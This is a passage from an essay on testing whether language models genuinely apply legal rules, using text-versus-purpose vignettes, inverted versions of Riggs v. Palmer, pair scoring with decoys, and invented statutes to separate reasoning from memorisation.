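This method fails if the tester begins only with cases that the model got right, because G is then zero and ordinary instability looks like lost memory. A tester can easily make this mistake with *Riggs* by asking about Elmer once, seeing the right answer, and then asking about Walter. If a model disinherits each of them 90% of the time, the names make no difference, but in 9% of such tests (0.9 × 0.1) it will still disinherit Elmer and let Walter keep the farm. Asking about each a hundred times, in several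 wordings, would show that the two rates are about the same.

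## Newly written versions of the park rule

Renaming *Riggs* does little to disguise it, but the park rule has no fixed facts, so a tester can write any number of new incidents for it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, released March 2025, revised August 2026) does this for the park rule and three similar rules. It compares how people and language models judged incidents already on the web with how they judged new ones written after the models' training cut-offs. If the models were only repeating their training data, their answers should match people's less closely on the new incidents.

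### How people weigh a rule's words and its purpose

The study borrows its method from experiments on people. These use vignettes, very short stories that state a rule and its purpose, then describe what somebody did. Suppose a rule bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty trainers violates both the text and the purpose of the rule, while one with clean bare feet violates neither. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates only the text, and one with muddy bare feet violates only the purpose. These text-only and purpose-only cases are the useful ones, because a reader who follows the text and a reader who follows the purpose will disagree about whether the visitor broke the rule.

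Struchiner and colleagues asked 200 volunteers about four rules, including Hart's park rule and a version of Fuller's ban on sleeping in a station. Volunteers judged that the person had broken the rule in 93% of answers when the act went against both the rule's words and its purpose, 62% when it went against only the words, 22% when it went against only the purpose, and 4% when it went against neither. So the words mattered more, but the purpose mattered as well. The 98 volunteers with some legal training answered much like the rest, with 58% for acts against only the words and 25% for acts against only the purpose.

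The park rule was the one exception. The researchers had chosen a toy car as an object that would violate the rule's wording without endangering anybody, but most people apparently didn't think it was a vehicle. Their average rating for whether the person had violated the wording was 2.53 out of 7. This isn't surprising, since toy cars were on Hart's list of doubtful objects. Without the ratings, the researchers might have concluded that people care less about the wording of park rules than about the wording of other rules.

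The balance between text and purpose also depends on what else people are asked. In another experiment by Struchiner and colleagues, with 364 people, text-only and purpose-only cases got almost the same ratings for rule-breaking (3.46 and 3.54 out of 7) when people weren't asked about blame. When people also had to rate how blameworthy the person was, the rating for text-only cases rose to 4.58, while purpose-only cases stayed about the same at 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues think the extra question leads people to treat rule-breaking and blame as separate matters, and so to read the rule more literally. Asking a model for its verdict and its moral opinion in the same prompt might change the verdict in the same way.

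Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues found in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023) that much of what looks like attention to purpose is moral judgment. They gave 127 law students rules with good or bad purposes. In one vignette, a king sets a speed limit of 30 km/h, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Ratings for rule-breaking rose by about two points out of seven when the conduct defeated a good purpose, but by only 0.35, which could be chance, when it defeated a bad one. If the students had considered only what the rule-maker wanted, the bad purposes should have affected their ratings too.

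A second experiment used morally acceptable rules and varied the person's character. In one vignette, a blind person brought a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that banned dogs, and in some versions the person was also cruel to the dog. Across four vignettes in which the person broke the rule's text but not its purpose, bad behaviour raised the average rating for rule-breaking from 2.60 to 4.37, although it was unrelated to either the text or the purpose.

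The rules that researchers later gave to models all had decent purposes. A model whose answers match people's may be weighing the rule's purpose, or it may just be treating inconsiderate behavior as a violation. Adding a few rules with bad purposes would help distinguish these explanations.

### Old vignettes and matched new ones

Nunes and colleagues used four rules, which banned dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. Each rule had four incidents in an old version and four in a new one, which makes 32 vignettes. The restaurant set looked like this:

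| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the ban on dogs | To prevent interruptions by unruly pets | To stop noisy pets disturbing customers |
| Breaks words and purpose | An unruly pet dog | A noisy pet dog |
| Breaks words only | A blind man's well-trained guide dog | A disabled man's well-behaved service dog |
| Defeats purpose only | A naughty pet monkey | A squawking pet parrot |
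| Does neither | Colleagues meet over dinner | Two friends have lunch |

The researchers had 115 people each read either the 16 old vignettes or the 16 new ones and rate how much they agreed that the person broke the rule. They also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B on the same material 240 times each. They discarded 62 of GPT-4o's runs because these had failed an attention check or given numbers outside the scale. The four models' training cut-offs fell between August 2023 and May 2024, before the new vignettes existed.

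Models usually vary their answers less than people do, so the researchers tried ten temperature settings on each model and kept the one closest to the human spread. The best setting was 0.4 for Claude and 1.8 for GPT-4o, which suggests that using one temperature for all models would have made a poor comparison. Even at the best settings, the models' answers varied much less than people's. The average standard deviation for a vignette was 0.32 among people and between 0.05 and 0.21 among the models, and on some vignettes a model gave the same answer every time.

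Running a model 240 times is closer to asking one person the same questions 240 times than to asking 240 people. The answers vary so little that even a tiny difference between vignettes will be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values. The table shows how much the ratings rose when an act broke the rule's words, and how much they rose when it defeated the rule's purpose.

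| | Old vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of words, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Effect of words, four models | 3.36 to 4.2 | 2.63 to 3.55 |
| Effect of purpose, four models | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.42 to 3.2 |

Both words and purpose clearly affected every model's ratings, on the new vignettes as well as the old. People's ratings also responded to both.

The figures also give reason to doubt that the models were repeating published answers. If the models had learned how people responded to the old vignettes, they should resemble people more closely on those than on the new ones, but the opposite seems to have happened. All four models gave the words more weight than people did on the old vignettes, while the human figure falls within the models' range on the new ones.

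### A difference that nobody had predicted

Before collecting any data, Nunes and colleagues registered a prediction that words and purpose would carry the same weight in the new vignettes as in the old, since they had written the new ones to match. Instead, people and all four models gave the words less weight on the new vignettes.

The researchers count this as evidence of competence. Nobody had published responses to the new vignettes, and their writers hadn't noticed that they differed from the old ones, so the models can't have copied the difference. This is a very good argument against verbatim recall. It also shows the value of testing people on the same material, because without human ratings, a tester could easily have mistaken the models' drop for lost memory.

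But the claim that the models reacted just as people did is too strong. The human drop was 0.30 points. The paper gives t-values (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 29.79 and 27.58 for the two human figures, which puts both standard errors at about 0.10. The margin of error on the drop is therefore 1.96 × √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.28, so the true drop among people could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6. The bottom of the models' range fell by 0.73 and the top by 0.65. These ranges don't give the change for each model, but a typical model probably shifted about twice as much as people did. The models also gave the rule's purpose more weight on the new vignettes, whereas the only significant change reported for people was in the weight of its wording.

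The four models learned from much of the same web text, so whatever moved one model's results probably moved the others' too. Their moving in the same direction therefore doesn't count as four separate confirmations. Even if the small drop in the human results were a fluke, the models would have had roughly an even chance of moving the same way.

The reason the new vignettes differed is unknown, but it may have been a detail as small as the parrot. A squawking parrot is plainly the nuisance the new restaurant rule was meant to stop, while a monkey described only as naughty may not have bothered anyone.

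Another possibility is that the new vignettes state slightly more obvious purposes, which would lead people to apply the words less strictly. In an experiment, Flanagan and colleagues varied how easily a reader could guess a rule's purpose from its words. A ban on phones in class might be meant to make pupils pay attention, which is easy to guess, or to reduce envy over expensive accessories, which isn't. On a four-point scale, text-only cases averaged about 3.3 when the purpose was hard to guess and about 2.6 when it was easy. It made no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose. A tester could check for this by asking a separate group of readers to guess each rule's purpose before using the rule.

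### Newer models and reworded instructions

The August 2026 revision repeats the experiment with Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. It also rewords the general instructions before the questions and reverses the rating scale in some runs. The rules' words and purpose still influenced the ratings most, and the models again read the rules less literally in the new vignettes. The median correlation between the models' ratings and people's was about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

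The stability is reassuring, since reordering "yes or no" was enough to change many verdicts in the insurance disputes described earlier. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because even answers that ignore the rule's purpose completely can correlate highly with people's answers. In one experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, people who had time to think said that the person had broken the rule in 6% of cases that went against neither its words nor its purpose, 26% of cases that went against only its purpose, 67% of cases that went against only its words and 96% of cases that went against both. A reader who judged only by the words would answer 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%, which has a correlation of 0.93 with the human figures.

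Cases that violate both the rule's text and its purpose, or neither, are easy, so they raise the correlation for almost any sensible reader. The separate effect of purpose is better evidence that the models did more than match words. A tester could also report the correlation for only the cases that violate the text or the purpose but not both.

### Telling a model to hurry

Those figures come from an experiment on time pressure with 359 people and eight rules, one of which banned cars from a park. One group had to answer within four seconds. The other had to wait 15 seconds, could reread the vignette and wrote a short explanation. People who waited were more literal. They were more likely to say that someone had broken the rule in text-only cases and less likely in purpose-only cases. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that people start from a moral reaction and can partly override it if they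 have time. Since the slower group could also reread the vignette and had to explain its answers, the delay alone may not account for the whole difference.

A model that answers with a single token (a word, number or piece of a word) does the same amount of computation for that token whether the prompt mentions four seconds or fifteen, so what causes the effect in people can't cause it in the model. If the model still shows the effect, it must come from the words of the prompt and what the model has learned about people, perhaps from the published experiment itself.

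Nunes and colleagues tested this by adding a reminder after each vignette, telling the model either that it had only four seconds to answer or that it must reflect for 15 seconds first. GPT-4o and Llama ignored the reminder. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did not, as these percentages of "broke the rule" answers show:

| | Text-only, four seconds | Text-only, 15 seconds | Purpose-only, four seconds | Purpose-only, 15 seconds |
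|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 67 | 43 | 26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54 | 70 | 46 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89 | 98 | 18 | 24 |

Gemini's figures for text-only cases are very close to the human ones. But its answers to purpose-only cases hardly changed, and Claude's answers to those cases moved in the opposite direction to people's. A model that had simply learned the published result should have reproduced the human pattern for both kinds of case.

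The first version of the paper interpreted either result in the model's favour. A model that ignored the reminder might be applying the rule well at speeds where people can't, and a model that followed it might be sensitive to the setting in which people apply rules. An experiment can't support a conclusion that every possible result would support equally well. The revision argues instead that a competent model should ignore a time limit that doesn't affect it, and it treats the human pattern as a possible sign of memorisation.

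By that standard the newer models did worse. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the full human pattern, giving the words more weight and the purpose less when told to wait. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 also reacted to the reminder, but unlike people, they gave the purpose more weight when told to wait. The effects were fragile. The researchers repeated the analysis on six subsets of the data, one for each of four wordings of the instructions and two versions of the rating scale. Words and purpose mattered in all six, but the reminder changed the weight Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the words in only four.

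Nunes and colleagues suspect that smaller models rely more on memorised patterns, and they suggest comparing different sizes of the same model. That comparison is needed because the evidence for a link with size is thin. Qwen 3, one of the supposedly smaller models, has 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to its name, and Llama 3.2, which was unaffected by the reminder, has 90 billion. The two models that copied people come from companies that don't publish their models' sizes. They are also newer than the first four, so their training data may include more about the human experiment. The second round also collected about 10,000 answers from each model, several times as many as the first, so it could detect weaker effects.

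A model could also reproduce the human pattern without remembering this experiment. It might have learned from ordinary writing that people in a hurry go by their gut feeling, and then answered as someone in a hurry would. To distinguish this from memory of the experiment, a tester could invent a condition with no published result, such as telling the model that the person answering has just run up a flight of stairs, and collect human data only after the model has answered.

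### Asking for more reasoning

Users can choose how much some newer models reason before answering. The revised paper's final study varied this setting for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B, with 60 responses from each at low, medium and high effort. Effort made no significant difference for three of the five. GPT-OSS was more likely to answer that people had broken the rule at low effort than at medium or high. The effect of the rule's wording on Claude Sonnet 5's answers fell slightly as effort increased, from 0.79 to 0.69.

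Claude's change goes against the 2025 version's suggestion that reasoning models might be more literal, as people are when they have time to think. The change is also small and appeared in only one of five models.

The models' answers were generally stable across levels of reasoning effort, and the researchers take this as a sign of fluency. They reason that someone who has mastered the idea of a rule shouldn't need a long chain of reasoning to see that a guide dog is different from a noisy pet. That is plausible, but a model that recalls its answers would also give the same ones at every level of effort. The study used the vignettes from the 2023 human experiments, and all five models have later training cut-offs, so they may have seen the vignettes in training. The study therefore can't distinguish fluency from recall. Repeating it with unpublished vignettes would be a much better test.

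It is also unclear how much extra reasoning took place. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced written reasoning for only 3 of its 24 responses at high effort. The reasoning that the researchers could read tended to be literal, even in purpose-only cases, and seldom mentioned a rule's purpose. Yet purpose affected every model's verdicts, so grading only the written reasons would have underestimated its influence.

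### What the new vignettes rule out

The 2025 version of the paper concludes from its first experiment that memorised responses to particular vignettes don't explain why models resemble people. The evidence supports this well, because the models responded to both words and purpose in stories that nobody had yet published, and their answers reflected a difference between the two sets that the writers had missed.

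Template matching is harder to exclude because the new vignettes stay close to the old ones. In the restaurant set, the guide dog becomes a service dog and the monkey becomes a parrot, which leaves them even closer to the originals than the pasture case is to *Riggs*. A model could recognise the stock story of the disabled customer with an assistance dog and give the stock answer without considering why this restaurant banned dogs. It might also have learned that American disability law generally requires restaurants to admit service dogs, and so apply that existing exception instead of working one out from the rule's purpose.

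The wording of the restaurant set reveals even more of the answers. In both versions, the word "dog" appears in exactly the two incidents that violate the rule's wording, and the word "pet" appears in exactly the two that defeat its purpose. A program that searched only for these two words could sort all eight incidents correctly. The models probably did not rely on such a search, and the other three rules may not have the same flaw. But correct answers to vignettes that a two-word search can solve are weak evidence that a reader has weighed anything. To remove the cue, the writer could make the noisy animal a spaniel, let the well-behaved one be somebody's pet, and have the two friends at lunch discuss dog food.

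The unexpected shift is the best evidence against template matching. A model that treated the service dog as if it were the guide dog should have rated both sets alike, and none did. Models also change their answers for trivial reasons, so the shift alone wouldn't prove much, but it was in the same direction as the human shift.

The 2025 version also concedes that the same judgments can fit many different generalisations. Suppose people say that a driver broke a park rule and a visitor broke a shoe rule, where both acts violated the rule's wording and its purpose. They then say that someone who used a phone in class, without defeating the purpose of the ban, did not break the rule. The obvious explanation is that they judge by purpose, but they might instead be more lenient about phones than about cars and shoes. Using more varied rules and incidents eliminates more of these rival explanations.

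A new set for the park rule could apply these lessons:

> The council bans vehicles from Almond Park so that nobody walking there is knocked down.
>
> 1. On a busy Sunday, Rosa rides her motorbike along the main path.
> 2. At three in the morning, when the park is empty, Owen drives his van across it.
> 3. On a busy Sunday, Dev gallops his horse along the main path.
> 4. On a busy Sunday, Lena sits by the main path and reads a magazine about old vehicles.

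A reader who follows the rule's words should object to Rosa and Owen, and one who follows its purpose should object to Rosa and Dev. The word "vehicles" appears only in the incident that breaks neither the words nor the purpose, and the busy Sunday appears in one harmless incident and both dangerous ones. Readers would still have to rate the set first, in case many of them think a horse is a vehicle or that Owen might hit somebody in the dark. A model will also recognise the setting, because the set is about vehicles in a park. The tester could give the same structure to a less familiar rule, such as a ban on ladders in an orchard, and compare the results.

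The main analysis in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* pools all four of its rules, so the results don't show how well any model handled the park rule alone, which has by far the most commentary of the four. Comparing the park rule with the shoe rule would be a simple way to look for an effect of fame, if the researchers first checked that people find the two equally easy.

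### How a new set becomes an old one

The new vignettes became public in March 2025. The paper that introduced them prints the restaurant set beside the old one, and the researchers posted all their vignettes and data online. The training data for later models may therefore include the stories, the human ratings and the finding that people are less literal about the new set.

This affects the four models in the repeat experiment differently. GPT-5 Mini has a stated cut-off of May 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash one of January 2025, so the vignettes were still unpublished when their training data ended. Claude 4.5 Haiku's cut-off is July 2025. Qwen 3's is June 2025, a date that comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and not from Qwen's developer. The paper may have been in the training data of these last two models. If they also interpret the rules less literally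 in the new vignettes, they could be copying that result from the paper. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that the material may have been partly available to the newer models.

The split offers a rough test of whether publication mattered. If it did, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen 3 should be closer to people on the new vignettes, relative to the old ones, than the other two models are. With only two models on each side, all from different companies, a small difference wouldn't mean much. Comparing successive models from the same company, one trained before the release and one after, would be more convincing.

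Whether a set of variants is new therefore depends on the model being tested, and anyone who reuses the set has to record when each vignette first became public. That date can be long before the journal article appeared, because a preprint or data file may have been posted first.

Keeping every vignette secret would keep them new to later models, but then nobody else could find a fault like the telltale "pet". One compromise is to publish half the vignettes with the full method and keep the other half offline for testing later models. The vignettes need human ratings before they are split, since the old and new ones show that even careful writers can't match sets by eye. If a later model does much better on the published half than on the hidden one, and people find them equally hard, contamination is a likely reason. The hidden half won't stay hidden indefinitely, because testing a commercial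 model means sending the vignettes to the company that runs it.

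## Inverting the facts

An inverted variant keeps the famous story but changes one decisive fact so that the usual answer is wrong. Suppose Walter Colter, the renamed Elmer Palmer, kills his grandfather in self-defence instead of for the farm. He should now inherit, but a model that repeats the usual answer will disinherit him. A recognisable story is a weakness in an isomorphic variant, but it is useful in an inverted one because it makes the model more likely to give the memorised answer.

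### Contrast sets and CheckList

Law teachers have long changed one fact in a hypothetical and asked the class the question again. Researchers began testing language software in a similar way around 2020. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020), experts on ten existing datasets made small changes to the test questions that usually changed the right answer. The paper calls each question and its altered versions a contrast set. Models did up to 25% worse on the altered questions, which suggested that they had used shortcuts to answer many of the originals correctly.

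*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that borrows a related idea from software engineering. One kind of CheckList test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. Another makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction. A legal test needs both kinds of change. The paper's scores are only of historical interest, because the models of 2020 were far weaker than today's.

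### Three inversions of Riggs

The Colter version of *Riggs* is a better starting point than the version with the original names. If a question says that Elmer Palmer acted in self-defence, a model may treat this as a mistake about a real case and answer from the facts of that case. Walter is fictional, so there is no real case for the question to contradict.

In the Colter version, Walter poisons his grandfather Henry to stop him from changing the will, and a jury convicts him of murder. Each inversion replaces those two sentences and leaves the rest of the story alone:

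> 1. Henry told Walter that he was going to change the will, and they quarrelled. Henry cornered Walter in the barn and attacked him with an axe. Walter hit him once with a spade, which was the only way to save his own life, and Henry died. Two neighbours saw the whole fight.
> 2. Henry was planning to change the will. A pedlar whom Walter had never met poisoned Henry to steal his cash box. A jury convicted the pedlar of murder. Walter had no part in the crime and knew nothing about it.
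> 3. Five years before he died, Henry had given Walter the farm by a registered deed and kept no rights in it. Walter poisoned Henry after a quarrel about a debt. A jury convicted Walter of murder.

In all three, Walter claims the farm, the daughters object, and the question is who should have it. The expected answer is Walter.

In the self-defence case, as in the earlier version where the grandfather died by accident, the grandson has committed no crime, so Earl's maxim doesn't apply. The daughters could argue that Walter's blow stopped Henry from changing the will as he wanted, but a plan to change a will has no legal effect until the testator carries it out. The daughters would have no better claim if Henry had died of a stroke on the way to his lawyer.

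The legal doubt is about force, because someone who uses more than necessary may be guilty of manslaughter, and legal systems differ on which kinds of manslaughter bar a killer from inheriting. Saying that a jury acquitted Walter wouldn't be enough either. A criminal jury acquits if it has a reasonable doubt, but a civil court needs less proof and could still find that the killing was unlawful. The story therefore includes the neighbours and says that Walter had no other way to survive.

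The answer to the pedlar case is the hardest of the three to dispute. Walter gains from a murder he didn't commit, and no version of the maxim punishes an heir for a stranger's crime. A reader could reach a different answer only by suspecting that Walter was involved, which the case's last sentence rules out.

In the deed case, Walter is still a murderer, but he owned the farm before the killing and gained nothing by it. Earl defended his ruling by arguing that it took nothing Elmer owned, but Henry's daughters want the court to take something Walter does own.

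This answer depends on more careful wording than the others. If Henry had kept the right to live on the farm for life, killing him would have given Walter possession sooner, and a court might not let him keep that advantage. French law allows a gift to be undone if the recipient tries to kill the giver, so the story should say that Wexmoor has no such rule. The question must be about the farm alone, since Walter should still lose whatever else the will leaves him. The writer also has to change Walter's motive, because killing Henry for a farm he already owned would make no sense.

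The deed case is probably the most informative because it separates gain from blame. A model that simply rules against bad people will pass the first two inversions and fail the third. The self-defence case is most likely to be contaminated, since lawyers who write about slayer statutes routinely explain that the statutes don't cover lawful killings.

### Scoring by pairs

Suppose a tester writes many originals, each with one inversion, and every question has two possible answers. A model that always gives the canonical answer scores 100% on the originals and 0% on the inversions. Its average is 50%, the same as for a model that guesses at random, though the two behave very differently.

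Pair scoring gives credit only if the model gets both the original and its inversion right. The model that always gives the canonical answer scores 0%. The coin-flipper scores 25%, because it has to be right twice (0.5 × 0.5). Gardner and colleagues used the same kind of measure, counting the contrast sets a model got completely right.

Many studies report only the two separate scores, but these limit what the pair score can be. If a model gets a share a of the originals right and a share b of the inversions, then

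max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ pair score ≤ min(a, b)

If a model gets 90% of the originals and 60% of the inversions right, its pair score must be between 50% and 60%. The score can't exceed 60% because the model has to get the inversion right to get the pair right. It is 50% if the model's mistakes on originals and inversions never fall in the same pair.

Pair scores are also easier to interpret than the size of a drop. In the "None of the other answers" test by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, o3-mini and Meta's older Llama-2-7B both lost about 27% of their accuracy on the English MMLU questions. But o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, while Llama-2-7B, which had less accuracy to lose, fell from 40% to 29%. o3-mini must therefore have got both the original and altered versions right for at least 54% of the questions, and Llama-2-7B for at most 29%.

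The three inversions of *Riggs* are all paired with the same original, so a model that gets the original wrong fails all three pairs. A tester who wants a reliable pass rate needs many different originals.

### Altered versions of famous problems

The closest published experiments to these inversions come from medical ethics. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group, Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered well-known dilemmas for a 2025 paper, *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*. In one dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child, and the doctors have to decide whether to override them. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents had already consented, many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

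They also altered an old puzzle about a boy who is hurt in a car accident with his father. The surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!", and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. The new version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. The transfusion case is more like a legal hypothetical, because the parents' refusal is the fact that justifies the usual answer, just as Elmer's crime is in *Riggs*.

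For *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), Yan, Xu and colleagues collected a larger set of 158 simple problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level, and changed a phrase or so in each so that it needed a different solution. One problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered problems. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went from 86% to 23%.

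Of these altered problems, 32 are unusually hard for a model because they have no solution. The models almost always invented one, and o1 was right on only 14% of them. But without those 32 problems, o1 would still score only about 34% on the altered set, so they don't explain the collapse.

A model might also have assumed that the question contained a typo, since someone who asks when two cars will meet usually means that they are approaching each other. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with a note saying that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. o1's score on the altered problems rose to 41%, so assumed typos may explain part of its failure, but most of the gap remained.

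Extra reasoning before answering had mixed effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on Yan and colleagues' altered problems with its reasoning mode on and 27% with it off. On Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' altered logic puzzles, the reasoning model o3 got 60% right and GPT-4o got 30%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. o3 and GPT-4o are different models, though, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

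Some of the failures are also due to the puzzles themselves. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, a man stands in heavy rain on a hot day and calls his dog, which crosses a river without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The puzzle asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The heat rules out ice, so the dog must be bald. A model that answers "frozen" has repeated the stock solution, but plenty of sensible people might do the same. A legal inversion that relied on an equally strained fact would have the same problem.

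The choice of puzzles can also exaggerate the failure rate. The people who simplified famous puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* were instructed to check that large models still got the new version wrong, and to try again if the models got it right. This is a good way to collect examples of a weakness, but it can't show how common the weakness is, because the writers discarded the versions that models handled well. A tester who writes ten inversions of *Riggs* and keeps only the three that a model gets wrong has the same problem.

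### Newer models

*The Riddle Riddle*, the most recent of these experiments (June 2026), pairs each of 30 genuine riddles with a version that has no trick. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish and have one each. The solution is that they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there can be four people. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question ten times. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. By the formula above, their overall pair score was between 36% and 51%.

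The riddle format alone may have led the models to look for a trick, but memory of particular riddles also seems to have contributed to their errors. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and tested how well it could complete the rest word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

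All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the least and answered 91% of all the questions correctly, so it must have solved at least about 82% of the altered riddles, even if it solved every genuine one. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, which might have raised their scores. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a new model has the weakness that o1 had in 2025.

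The experiment also tested 100 people, who showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The rest had no stock solution to mislead them, whereas the models had probably read most of the solutions. Someone who has told the fishing riddle for years might also explain the four fish with a grandfather. For *Riggs*, a fair test would compare models with lawyers who know the case.

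### When a model suspects a trick

A model can also make the opposite mistake by treating the question as a trick and reversing an answer that should stand. Developers may encourage this if they train models on altered puzzles to stop them from repeating stock answers.

Yan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models to read the problems literally. Gemini 2.0 Pro improved from 21% to 32% on the altered problems but fell from 82% to 44% on the originals. Most models lost much less on the originals, but a warning to read carefully can do more harm than good. Models often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and wouldn't give a definite answer.

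Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in contracts. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, they used a language model to plant defects in real contracts, such as missing clauses and contradictory terms, then asked four models whether each document contained any discrepancy. When the planted defect was an ambiguity that conflicted with the law, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about 92% of the defective contracts in one of the two collections. But only 49% of the contracts it flagged were defective, and its overall accuracy was 48%, which implies that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts. If each contract and its altered copy count as a pair, its pair score can't have been much above 5%.

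Some of those flags may have been justified, since real contracts contain mistakes and the model only had to answer yes or no, not identify the mistake it had found. But flagging nearly every contract doesn't show that a model can tell a sound one from a defective one.

Pair scoring catches a model that treats every case as altered, because it gets the originals wrong. But a model could still get every pair right by recognising the original *Riggs* and answering it correctly, then reversing the answer whenever it notices a change, without checking whether the change matters.

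To catch this, the tester can add a decoy, which makes an equally noticeable change that should leave the answer alone. Each inversion of *Riggs* has a natural decoy, in which Walter still poisons Henry to stop him from changing the will and still loses the farm:

- Walter claimed at his trial that he had acted in self-defence, but the jury rejected this and convicted him of murder.
- The police first arrested a pedlar, but released him when Walter confessed.
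- Henry once had a deed drawn up to give Walter the farm, but tore it up without signing it.

The decoys use the same vocabulary as the inversions, so a model can't pass by reacting to the word "self-defence" or "deed". The table shows how four simple strategies would score, in percent, if the tester also counted triples. A triple is an original, an inversion and a decoy, and it counts only if the model gets all three right.

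| Strategy | Originals | Inversions | Decoys | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the canonical answer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Reverse the answer after any change | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Apply the law to the facts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three kinds of question should have the same instructions. If only the inversions came with a warning about tricks, the model could use the warning to tell which answers to reverse.

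### Whether anyone has tested Riggs and Kirby

No published study appears to test language models on *Riggs* or *Kirby*, either in the original form or with altered facts. The 110 Supreme Court cases that Zheng and colleagues gave to ten models can't have included *Kirby*, because every case in that set had a dissent. *Better Call CLAUSE* tests models on finding defects in contracts, not on deciding disputes. Of the three examples, researchers have thoroughly tested only the park rule, by crossing its text with its purpose.

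Any forecast for *Riggs* therefore rests on results from riddles, school problems and medical dilemmas, and there are reasons to doubt that those results would carry over. A riddle has one short answer, repeated many times on the web. Legal commentary on *Riggs* gives the outcome but also explains at length that the outcome depended on the crime, so the training data of a model trained on it includes the reason the pedlar case should be decided differently. That could make inversions of *Riggs* easier than inversions of riddles.

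*Kirby* is harder to invert. Field's opinion already covers the obvious change, which is to make the warrant civil. A less familiar inversion keeps the valid murder warrant but gives the sheriff a corrupt motive. He knows that the boat will dock in an hour, but he stops it in midstream to delay a rival's letter. He now intends to obstruct the mail, so Field's argument about "wilfully" no longer protects him, and Congress had no reason to excuse him. A court might still hold that the arrest was lawful whatever his motive, so the expected conviction is less certain than Walter's right to inherit in the pedlar case.

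A first test of *Riggs* would take only 140 short questions, with one original, three inversions and three decoys each asked 20 times. It could show whether a model wrongly answers that Walter cannot inherit when the pedlar committed the crime, but not how often the model makes such mistakes across the law. Estimating that would take many more cases with certain answers. These are easier to produce in tax law, because a program can calculate how the tax due changes when a number in the facts changes.

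## Invented and altered statutes

A test writer can also keep the story and change the law. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for language models, treats recalling a rule and applying it to the facts as separate skills. A question about *Riggs* under New York law requires both, so a model may get it right by remembering the rule, the result or both. If the prompt supplies an invented statute, the model has no stored rule to recall and has to read the one in the prompt. If that rule contradicts a famous one, the model also has to ignore the famous one.

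A statute that lets a killer inherit, like the earlier example of interference, tests this because almost everything a model has read about murderous heirs supports the opposite result. Inverting the facts, as in the pedlar case, doesn't test it, because Walter Colter keeps the farm under ordinary inheritance law, which appears throughout the training data.

Bar examiners have used the same idea for decades to test whether people can work with unfamiliar law. The Multistate Performance Test, part of the bar exam in many US states, is set in the fictitious state of Franklin. Candidates get a file of facts and a small library of statutes and cases, and must write something a junior lawyer might, such as a memo or a client letter. The cases are a mix of real, altered and invented ones, and examiners warn candidates not to assume that a familiar-looking case is the one they remember.

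### Statutes made of nonsense words

The purest version of this test uses invented statutes written with nonsense words. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) first tested GPT-3 on SARA (the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a 2020 dataset with nine sections of the US tax code and 376 short cases about taxpayers called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan. They couldn't tell how much GPT-3's patchy memory of real tax law was affecting its answers, so they turned to invented statutes.

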